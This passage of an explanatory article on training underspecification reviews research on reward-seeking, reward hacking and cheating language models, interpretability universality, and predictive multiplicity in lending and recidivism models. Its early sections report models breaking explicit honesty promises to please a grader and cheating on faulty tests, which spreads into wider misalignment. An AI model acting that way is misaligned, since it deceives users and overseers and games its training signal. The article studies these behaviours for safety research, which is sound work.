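1. Write two collections of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
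2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each collection.
3. Give both copies a task in which they can finish the work only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
4. Compare how often they break it. The more closely the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might recognise this as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

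Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Averaged over 14 tests of coding style, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, such as for double quotation marks, over those of users or developers as training continued. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, which makes it less likely that later versions simply follow all such documents more closely.

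In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised the average shift in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a LessWrong user called vigji applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence against the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

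### How a trait can spread without being rewarded

Reward-seeking can become more common even if the grader never rewards it directly. It only has to occur more often in answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple version, where each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the change in the trait's average frequency is

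Cov(trait, reward) / average reward.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its answers. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.8, and the others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.53, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027, and the share of answers with this reasoning rises by 0.027/0.53, from 10% to about 15%. If no answer contains this reasoning, the covariance is zero and the reasoning can't become more common.

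The paper tests the equation on a very simple learner that chooses from a fixed table of actions. A trait with no effect on the reward rose when it was positively correlated with the quality of the actions and fell when it was negatively correlated. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with measurements, so that developers can address the causes of misaligned traits.

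If reward-seeking and ordinary answers earn the same reward, the covariance in the formula is zero and selection favours neither. The result then depends on how common each strategy was at the start and on chance. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the similar point that the strategies a model happens to try early in training can strongly influence the solution it learns.

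Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to have an advantage because it works in many environments. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in every kind of task, while a trick that helps in only one kind is reinforced only there. But a model can also earn high rewards by learning what works in each task, without representing the grader.

### Whether training data determine a model's aims

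Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that training data don't determine a model's aims. Most methods for aligning a model change its training data, for instance by adding examples of good behaviour or people's judgements of its answers. This training is still underspecified, so good results in training and on standard tests aren't enough to show that a model has the intended aims. The maze agents that learned colour instead of shape are a simple example.

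The usual remedy is to add examples on which the possible solutions disagree. In the parentheses task, these would be strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking. Whatever example a developer adds, a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement will get a high reward on it. A grader that makes mistakes gives the reward-seeking model an advantage.

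One reply is that training has an inductive bias, so it reaches only a few of the solutions that fit the data. The experiments on emergent misalignment support this, since ordinary fine-tuning kept returning to the general solution. But a bias towards one solution is reassuring only if that solution is the intended one, and here the general solution was more harmful than the narrow one. The bias was also hard to foresee, since experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Knowing that training has a bias therefore gives us reason to expect similar behaviour from repeated runs, but isn't enough to predict what that behaviour will be.

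Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that inductive bias could favour the wrong aims even when the data distinguish between right and wrong ones. They compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has a slightly lower loss. The free-energy formula implies that Bayesian learning from few enough examples would favour the simple solution, but no one has proved that gradient descent has a similar bias.

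### The training run as the unit of analysis

To find out whether aims vary between runs, researchers have to repeat the training rather than ask one model more questions. Suppose the rate of bad behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08, and a study has four runs with 100 yes-or-no tests each. If the average rate is one half, treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025. Including the variation between runs raises it to about 0.047. With unlimited tests per run, it would still be 0.04 because there are only four runs.

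In a small number of runs, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on programming problems with faulty tests, so that it learned to cheat. These models also became more misaligned in other settings. Training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable largely prevented the wider misalignment, although the models still cheated. Such prompts are another way to get a narrow solution, though the researchers note that another group found no measurable benefit from them in the models it tested.

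They then tried to give the model the same message in advance by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model repeated this view when questioned and defended it in debates. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents. Overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

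Jose and Stastny pooled the test results from all runs to compute the error bars in their main chart, but they also compared the runs themselves with a permutation test. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways. Only the actual division puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008. This is the lowest p-value possible with groups of these sizes, however large the effect. With three runs in each group, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

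The test is good evidence that the documents raised the average score. A study with one run per condition could have found a difference anywhere from 0.01 to 0.30, depending on the seeds. But, as with the maze agents, four or five runs would probably miss rarer outcomes.

The o3 study is more limited in this respect, because all its saved versions come from a single reinforcement-learning run. Højmark and colleagues tested these versions on many examples, so the difference between the early and late versions is unlikely to be noise in the tests. But their intervals don't include the variation between runs, so we can't tell from them how often a run with another seed would become equally reward-seeking.

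## Whether equally accurate networks compute in the same way

Researchers who take a trained network apart to see how it works usually study a single run. Their findings apply to other runs only if those runs work in the same way. According to the universality hypothesis, they do: networks trained on similar data develop similar internal parts. The hypothesis comes in several versions, depending on what is supposed to be similar:

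- Features are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its hidden values. Two networks might both have a feature for French text.
- Circuits are groups of units or attention heads, with the connections between them, that together carry out one step of a computation.
- An abstract algorithm is a general description of the steps. Two networks can follow the same algorithm using different circuits, just as two programs can sort a list by the same method with different code.

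The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds more support for shared algorithms and recurring patterns of computation than for shared internal representations.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-studied test case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight.

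Both kinds of network place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. On an ordinary clock, p = 12 and k = 1, so 3 is at 90° and 10 is at 300°.

In the "clock" method, the network adds the two angles:

1. Multiply the coordinates of the two points, using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb. This gives the point for a + b.
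2. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

For 10 + 3, the angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

In the "pizza" method, the network averages the points instead:

1. Find the midpoint of the two points, which is cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
2. Double the midpoint's angle and keep its distance from the centre.
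3. Give each answer c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

For 10 + 3, the midpoint is at 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30° again. The midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, so all the scores are small. For 6 + 7, which has the same answer, the distance is 0.97 and the scores are almost four times as large. The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

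Networks handle numbers that are opposite on one circle by using several frequencies at once, because those numbers usually aren't opposite on another circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores on a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 (completely) to 1 (not at all). The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and an ordinary one 0.85, as the two formulas predict. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that checking the network's output for every input, as Zhong and colleagues did, confirms that it doubles the angle but doesn't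 explain how.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can lead it to learn a different algorithm. However, their clearest contrast is between networks that use different kinds of attention, so it is weaker evidence that networks differing only in their random seed learn different algorithms.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are cases of one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us find a number from its remainders, each of which narrows down the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

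This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime, but waves of different frequencies can narrow down the answer in a similar way. The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. A wrong answer that is too high by 7 scores cos(2π · 17 · 7/59) = 0.99 at frequency 17, almost the same as the correct answer's score of 1. But it scores −0.62 at frequency 3 and 0.19 at frequency 44. Without the extra factor in the pizza method, its total is 0.56, while the correct answer's is 3.

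McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of random frequencies proportional to log p is enough to separate the correct answer from the others with high probability. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew in proportion to log p, both in the supposed clock and pizza networks and in networks without attention. This agreement gives their description quantitative support and rules out some solutions, such as a table that stores every answer separately.

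Networks that learn the same algorithm can still use different frequencies. For p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, and therefore 3,654 possible sets of three. If two networks use different sets, an edit that removes one frequency from the first may have no effect on the second.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock method doesn't occur naturally at all. They looked at the values entering the hidden layer after the attention step, including those in models that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each frequency, these values formed the same disc in both kinds of network, as expected if both add the two points together. In a network that received the two numbers side by side, the values instead formed a torus, the surface of a ring.

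Both sets of measurements could be right. Zhong and colleagues found differences in the output scores, while the later study found similarity at an earlier stage, and the layers in between could change how the scores depend on the inputs. Whether the networks "compute in the same way" therefore depends partly on which stage we compare and how much detail we include. If we compare only their answers, all networks that add correctly are the same, however they work internally.

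### One network with many explanations

Researchers may explain two networks differently even when the networks compute in the same way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

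The same unit can be interpreted as computing different logical functions. Suppose its value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count values above 0.25 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 0.75 as "true".

They also tried the reverse approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. A candidate passed only if changing the matching units always had the effect that the algorithm predicts. They tested two algorithms for XOR. Both passed, and together they matched the network in 159 ways.

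As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

Here a single network with fixed weights has many explanations, which is a different problem from whether many networks share one explanation, as in modular addition. If we dissect two runs and get different explanations, we can't conclude that the runs differ unless we know how much the explanations vary when we dissect one run repeatedly. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. But an explanation chosen arbitrarily from thousands is a poor basis for comparing runs.

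### Circuits that vary with the prompts

The same problem occurs in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy from earlier text, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated the extraction three times for each model and set of tokens. The extraction method tests connections one by one and removes those whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions.

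The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but a circuit found with one group of tokens also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits also differed when the researchers repeated the extraction with tokens of the same frequency, and these differences also had little effect on what the circuits computed. A smaller replication, in which the models had to choose the verb form that agreed with a subject, gave the same pattern in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

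Finding no difference is convincing only if the method can detect one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and their method found separate circuits. Their result for Pythia doesn't rule out finer differences, such as different features within the same component, and it doesn't cover changes in prompt structure. They cite a study by Franco and colleagues in which differently worded prompts for one task led to systematically different circuits, but it didn't test whether each circuit also worked on the other prompts.

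All these comparisons are within single trained models, so they show how much circuits can vary without a change of seed. That variation is the baseline for comparing circuits between seeds.

### Features that change with the tool's seed

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden values from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a candidate feature. The autoencoder has its own random seed, so its features can vary even if the model under study stays the same.

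Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the autoencoder's random seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. So failing to find a feature in a second training run of a language model is weak evidence that the second model lacks it.

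The unstable features matter less than this figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the hidden values and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features tend to respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but as a group they can still reflect real structure in the model. For example, if a model uses a plane of directions, one autoencoder may describe it with axes at 0° and 90° and another with axes at 45° and 135°. The two autoencoders share no axes but describe the same plane.

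### Features that match after a rotation

When the language model's own seed changes, its hidden values can also be oriented differently. A transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the output, so separate runs are unlikely to use the same axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studied this in nine seeds of Pythia-70m. An autoencoder trained on one seed did badly on the others, and in most layers it reconstructed their hidden values less accurately than a constant average would. McCann then ran two models on the same text and found the rotation that best aligned their hidden values. With this one rotation applied, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

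McCann concludes that models trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, but these figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In a smaller transformer, an autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the hidden values. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation aligned the overall spread of the values. A more direct test is whether each feature responds to the same pieces of text in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between these responses was close to zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer, so the rotation removes only part of the difference.

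Another result is hard to reconcile with a purely random rotation. McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each seed, and the directions in their dictionaries matched without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers. If the models' axes were randomly rotated, the best match among about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions would typically be below 0.2. McCann suggests that a rotation affects only the part of the autoencoder that reads the hidden values, but the dictionary has to rebuild those same values, so a rotation should affect it too.

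### Evidence of convergence

Other studies find that separate runs have much in common. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs of a language model with three million weights and 16 attention heads, each run using a different random seed. They made small random changes to each head's weights and measured how closely the loss on each token varied with the overall loss. This gave 16 values for each token in its context, which they used to draw a map that placed tokens with similar values close together. Word beginnings, numbers, repeated phrases and other kinds of token appeared in similar places in all four runs, and the maps developed similarly during training.

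This suggests that the division of work among heads is similar across seeds. However, the comparison between seeds was mainly visual. In the model studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the 16 numbers, so similar overall shapes are less informative than the finer arrangement of the tokens.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the broader claim that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge towards a shared form, even if some are trained on images and others on text. To test this, researchers give two models matching inputs, such as pictures to one and their captions to the other, and compare which inputs each model represents as similar.

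How similar two networks appear depends on the measure used. Suppose one model places four items on a line, with cat at 0, dog at 1, car at 10 and bus at 12, and another places cat at 0, dog at 2, car at 5 and bus at 6. In both models, cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are car and bus, so a measure based on nearest neighbours gives perfect agreement. But the distance from dog to car is 9 in the first model and 3 in the second, so a measure based on distances shows a clear difference.

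*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two ways common measures can exaggerate convergence. Some scores rise with the width of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score, since two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so they can seem to converge when they don't. After correcting for both effects, the study found little evidence that the overall geometry of the representations converges, but still found agreement between models on which items are close neighbours.

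*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that this comparison mixed up the choice between near and distant items with the choice between relationships and exact distances. It introduces a measure of which links connect the whole set of items. In the example above, these would be cat–dog, dog–car and car–bus in both models. By this measure, models also converged on a large scale, even after correction. Agreement was much weaker when the measures took exact distances into account.

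In both studies, models are more alike in which inputs they represent as close together than in the exact geometry of their representations. But both studies compare different models, to test whether they become more alike as they become more capable. Two runs of the same training procedure might be more alike, since they share their architecture and data, but neither study measures this. A similar arrangement of inputs also doesn't show that the models use it to carry out the same steps.

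### What one dissection says about the next run

The more specific a finding about one network is, the less likely it is to hold for another. After studying one network trained on modular addition, we can reasonably expect the next one to combine a few waves, because researchers have found this in many networks with different seeds and architectures. But if the first network uses frequency 17, we can't expect the next to use that frequency or to store it in the same units. A claim about a particular direction or numbered feature in a language model is equally specific, and it may not hold even for a second autoencoder trained on the same model.

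General claims can also fail if more than one rule fits the training data. In the parentheses task, some networks learned to count and others learned to check nesting, so a perfect explanation of one network would have been wrong for many of the others.

As with the maze agents, a few runs are weak evidence about other runs. If all four seeds in a study share some structure, the standard 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs that lack it is still 53%. With one seed, any confidence about the next run has to come from theory or from similar cases.

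A better approach is to test the explanation on the new run. Researchers can align the two networks, make a change whose effect the explanation predicts, and check whether that effect occurs. If it does, the explanation is useful for both runs, even if their circuits look different. If it doesn't, repeating the analysis on the first run would help show whether the networks differ or the original explanation was one of many that happened to fit.

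## When equally accurate models decide differently about a person

Suppose a lender can use any of several models that are equally good at predicting who will repay a loan. If one model would approve an applicant and another would reject them, the decision depends on which model the lender happens to use. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and it is how underspecification affects an individual person.

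### Measuring the conflict

All the models that count as equally good form a Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give believable but conflicting accounts of a crime. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define it as

R = {g in H : accuracy(g) ≥ accuracy(g₀) − ε},

where H is the class of models under consideration, g₀ is the best of them and ε is the tolerance. If the best model is 90% accurate and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the set contains every model in the class with an accuracy of at least 88%.

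Two common measures compare the models in the set with a reference model h₀. Ambiguity is the share of people who get a conflicting prediction from at least one model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people on whom any single model disagrees with the reference. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, write them for n people as

ambiguity = (1/n) · Σᵢ max_h 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

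discrepancy = max_h (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they don't. Ambiguity allows a different model h for each person, while discrepancy uses the same one for everybody.

In the table, three models predict whether ten people will repay a loan. Each model is wrong about one person, shown in bold, so all three are 90% accurate.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
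|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model A | **no** | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **no** | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Model B predicts differently from model A for persons 1 and 2, and model C predicts differently from model A for persons 1 and 3. With A as the reference, the discrepancy is therefore 20%. Three people get a conflicting prediction from B or C, so the ambiguity is 30%.

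Ambiguity can only rise as models are added to the set. If ten models were each wrong about a different one of ten people, ambiguity would be 100%, even though nine of the ten models would agree about each person. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also use a conflict ratio, the share of models that give a person the less common prediction. This ratio is one third for persons 1 to 3 in the table and would be one tenth for everyone in the ten-model example. Its highest possible value is one half, when the models are evenly split.

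### Finding other good models

A program can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple models, such as small decision trees. This isn't feasible for neural networks, so researchers sample the set in one of three ways.

The most direct way to find models that disagree is to retrain the network many times and keep the runs that are accurate enough. This takes a lot of computation and finds only models that the chosen training procedure tends to reach. Another way is to adjust the weights of one trained network to change a prediction as much as possible while keeping the loss low. This can uncover conflicts that retraining would rarely produce, but it can miss solutions far from the starting network. Dropout sampling also starts from one trained network, but randomly switches off some of its units for each set of predictions. Baltz and colleagues note that this takes much less computation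 than either of the other methods. It too can miss distant solutions, and nobody would normally deploy the variants it produces.

Dropout sampling can also make ambiguity look alarmingly high. Baltz and colleagues applied it to networks they had trained to imitate other models on tasks from US census data, drawing 5,000 variants at each dropout rate. With at most 3% of units switched off, between 28% and 65% of people got a conflicting prediction about whether they had a job, but no variant disagreed with the reference on more than about 5% of people. For predictions about whether people had moved house, ambiguity ranged from 40% to 100% while discrepancy stayed close to zero. Ambiguity can be this high because there are so many variants. If each one changed the predictions for a random 0.1% of people, 99.3% of people would get a conflicting prediction from at least one of the 5,000.

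A smaller set of models can be more informative if the models are more varied. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the examples had random labels, so equally good models should split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, changing only the settings and seeds, and these trees greatly underestimated the conflict. Only 200 trees, each trained on its own random sample of 800 examples, gave a much more accurate estimate. Varying the training data had a similar benefit in a census task.

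They also compared retraining with a complete list of decision trees for COMPAS, a widely studied dataset on reoffending in the United States. The complete list of more than two million trees gave an ambiguity of 52%, and 500 retrained trees gave 48%. This is good evidence that a small, varied set can find most of the conflicts between simple models, but there is no such list to check the estimates for neural networks against. The artificial and census experiments also used a generous tolerance of 10 percentage points. In the census task, a tree with 68% accuracy counted as equal to one with 78%, so some of the conflict there may come from less accurate trees.

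### Which random choices cause conflict

How much the models conflict also depends on which random choices vary between runs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets. Within each pool, either one random choice varied (the starting weights, the data order or the dropout pattern) or all three did. They then looked at the networks whose accuracy was within a small tolerance, at most 3 percentage points, of the best in the pool.

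On CIFAR-10, networks that were about 86% accurate gave conflicting labels to up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was about 93%, the share was usually below 20%.

On the three datasets without images, such as measurements of spoken letters, varying the starting weights generally produced fewer near-best networks than varying the data order or dropout, but more conflict among them. The number of near-best networks is therefore a poor guide to how much they conflict.

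The source of randomness mattered much less for the image networks, which fits Summers and Dinneen's results. The learning rate may be one reason, since it was 0.1 for the image networks and 0.001 for the others. Ly and Gong found that networks that start close together often end up alike when the learning rate is low. But the two groups also differed in architecture and data, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference was responsible.

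Apicella and colleagues also checked whether networks that gave the same prediction relied on the same features. For each pair of networks that agreed about an input, they ranked the input's features by estimated influence on each network's prediction and measured how much the tops of the two lists overlapped. If two top-ten lists share six features, the overlap is 60%. Overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights varied, especially on the datasets without images. Two models might refuse the same applicant for different reasons, which matters if the lender has to explain the refusal. However, different ranking methods can disagree even about a single network, so a low overlap doesn't prove that two networks compute in different ways.

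### Recidivism scores in Catalonia

Conflict can be much lower than the worst case, as Singh and Castillo found in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). They studied RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Its scores inform decisions about parole and prison conditions.

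Singh and Castillo gathered records of 17,542 releases and trained new models on the earlier ones. They used linear scoring models, which add up points for up to 43 features, rather than neural networks. They found 78 models with nearly the same training error. When tested on 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models agreed on 91% of them on average. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70%, so the ambiguity was about 30%. Most of the disputed cases were close to the threshold between high and low risk.

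To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest average agreement that K models with an average error rate L can have:

1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2],

where μ = K·L is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. In the loan table, K = 3 and L = 0.1, so μ and δ are both 0.3 and the lowest possible agreement is 80%. The three models reach this minimum because their mistakes don't overlap. For 78 models with an error rate of 35%, roughly that of the scoring models before the final search, the minimum is about 54%.

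The recidivism models agreed far more than this because they mostly made the same mistakes. If two models each have an error rate of 35% and disagree about 9% of people, they must both be wrong about roughly 30% of people. For most people who get a wrong prediction, switching to another model in the set wouldn't correct it.

The low level of conflict may also partly reflect how Singh and Castillo chose the models. All 78 had to have similar error rates across groups, and none could lower a person's score because of an adverse factor. They were also trained on the same data, and Frohnapfel and colleagues' results suggest that varying the data would reveal more conflict. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that another acceptable model could still give a different prediction for a person on whom all 78 agree.

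### Choosing cases for human review

Organisations can also use several models to decide which predictions a person should check. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose the score

|f̄(x) − ½| − average of |f_k(x) − f_k(v)|.

Here f̄(x) is the average probability that the models give to one of two labels, f_k is a single model, and v is a slightly altered version of the input x. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their average is 0.8, which is 0.3 above ½. If small changes to the input shift their outputs by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. Cases that score below a chosen threshold go to a human reviewer.

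Banerjee and colleagues tested this on BERT models that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They collected 100 models within 3 percentage points of the best and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them. The check missed about 40% of the errors with one model, 25% with three and 15% with all 100. Going from three models to ten gave most of the remaining improvement.

The check requires a lot of human work. The threshold rule allowed the share of reviewed cases to exceed the error rate by 15 percentage points. The error rate here was about 17%, so reviewers could have to check almost a third of all cases. Even then, if all the models are confident and wrong, the score is high and nobody reviews the case.

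### Whether the choice of model needs a justification

A lender can't defend its model as the most accurate one available if an equally accurate model would have approved an applicant it rejected. Frohnapfel and colleagues cite Black and colleagues' argument that organisations then have a greater need to justify not choosing a model with a better result for that person.

If several models are equally accurate, an organisation can use the one that discriminates least, and some legal scholars argue that firms should search for it. Suppose persons 1 and 2 in the loan table belong to a minority and the other eight don't. Models A and B each wrongly refuse a member of the minority, while model C doesn't. The lender loses no accuracy by choosing C and can give a reason for its choice. But C wrongly refuses person 3, whom both of the other models would have approved, so a choice that is fairer to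 a group can still seem arbitrary to an individual.

The benefit of such a search can also be small. Singh and Castillo looked for models with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. On the test data, the largest gap between groups fell from an average of about 6 percentage points in the models they started from to about 5.

Conflicting decisions aren't always bad. If every lender uses the same model, someone it wrongly rejects can't borrow anywhere, while different models would give that person another chance.

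Several remedies would make the result depend less on a single model. A majority vote of the three loan models gets all ten people right, but only because no two models make the same mistake. Singh and Castillo object that combining models makes decisions harder to interpret, a serious drawback in criminal justice. Another remedy is to choose a model at random, but they cite evidence that people tend to dislike this. Models can also abstain from disputed cases and leave them to human reviewers, but reviewers make mistakes too. Singh and Castillo cite research showing that both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending.

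They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. This follows the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table shows the results for people released in 2019.

| Method | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | Reoffenders labelled low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single scoring model (average of ten) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
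| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with a typical single model, the policy would wrongly label about 200 fewer people as high risk but miss about 77 more who reoffended. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this harm to public safety. The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for the policy, because most people in the test data didn't reoffend and the single models predicted reoffending too often. Raising a single model's threshold might have had a similar effect. The stronger argument is that the institution, not the prisoner, should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. That argument applies to punishment but not directly to loans or medical treatment.

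### Accuracy for individuals in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and criminal justice. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that measuring conflict between models could help providers, the organisations that develop these systems, to meet them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which they interpret broadly as how well a system does its intended job.
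2. Article 13 and Annex IV require information about performance for specific persons as well as overall.
3. If equally accurate models strongly disagree about a person, they can't make a reliable prediction for that person.
4. The conflict ratio is therefore a suitable measure of performance for an individual.

The second step is weaker than it looks because Frohnapfel and colleagues omit important words when they quote the Act. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the requirement as "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons", and it applies only "when appropriate". Its *Annex 4* page also refers to accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". This wording allows measures for individuals but doesn't clearly require them, so a provider could argue that separate accuracy figures for groups, such as women or older applicants, are enough.

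Article 15 doesn't settle the matter either. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires systems to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", referring to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A retrained model could arguably meet this requirement by staying as accurate as before, even if it changed its decisions about many people. Neither article mentions other models that the provider could have trained.

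Frohnapfel and colleagues are more modest in places, calling their measure one possible way to comply. They also recommend that organisations using these systems send high-conflict cases to a human, which they acknowledge goes beyond what the Act currently requires.

Providers have more time to prepare than Frohnapfel and colleagues expected. Their paper gives August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk rules, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, according to the version of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. When Frohnapfel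 and colleagues wrote, European standards bodies were still drafting the technical standards for measuring accuracy, which could determine whether figures for groups are enough.
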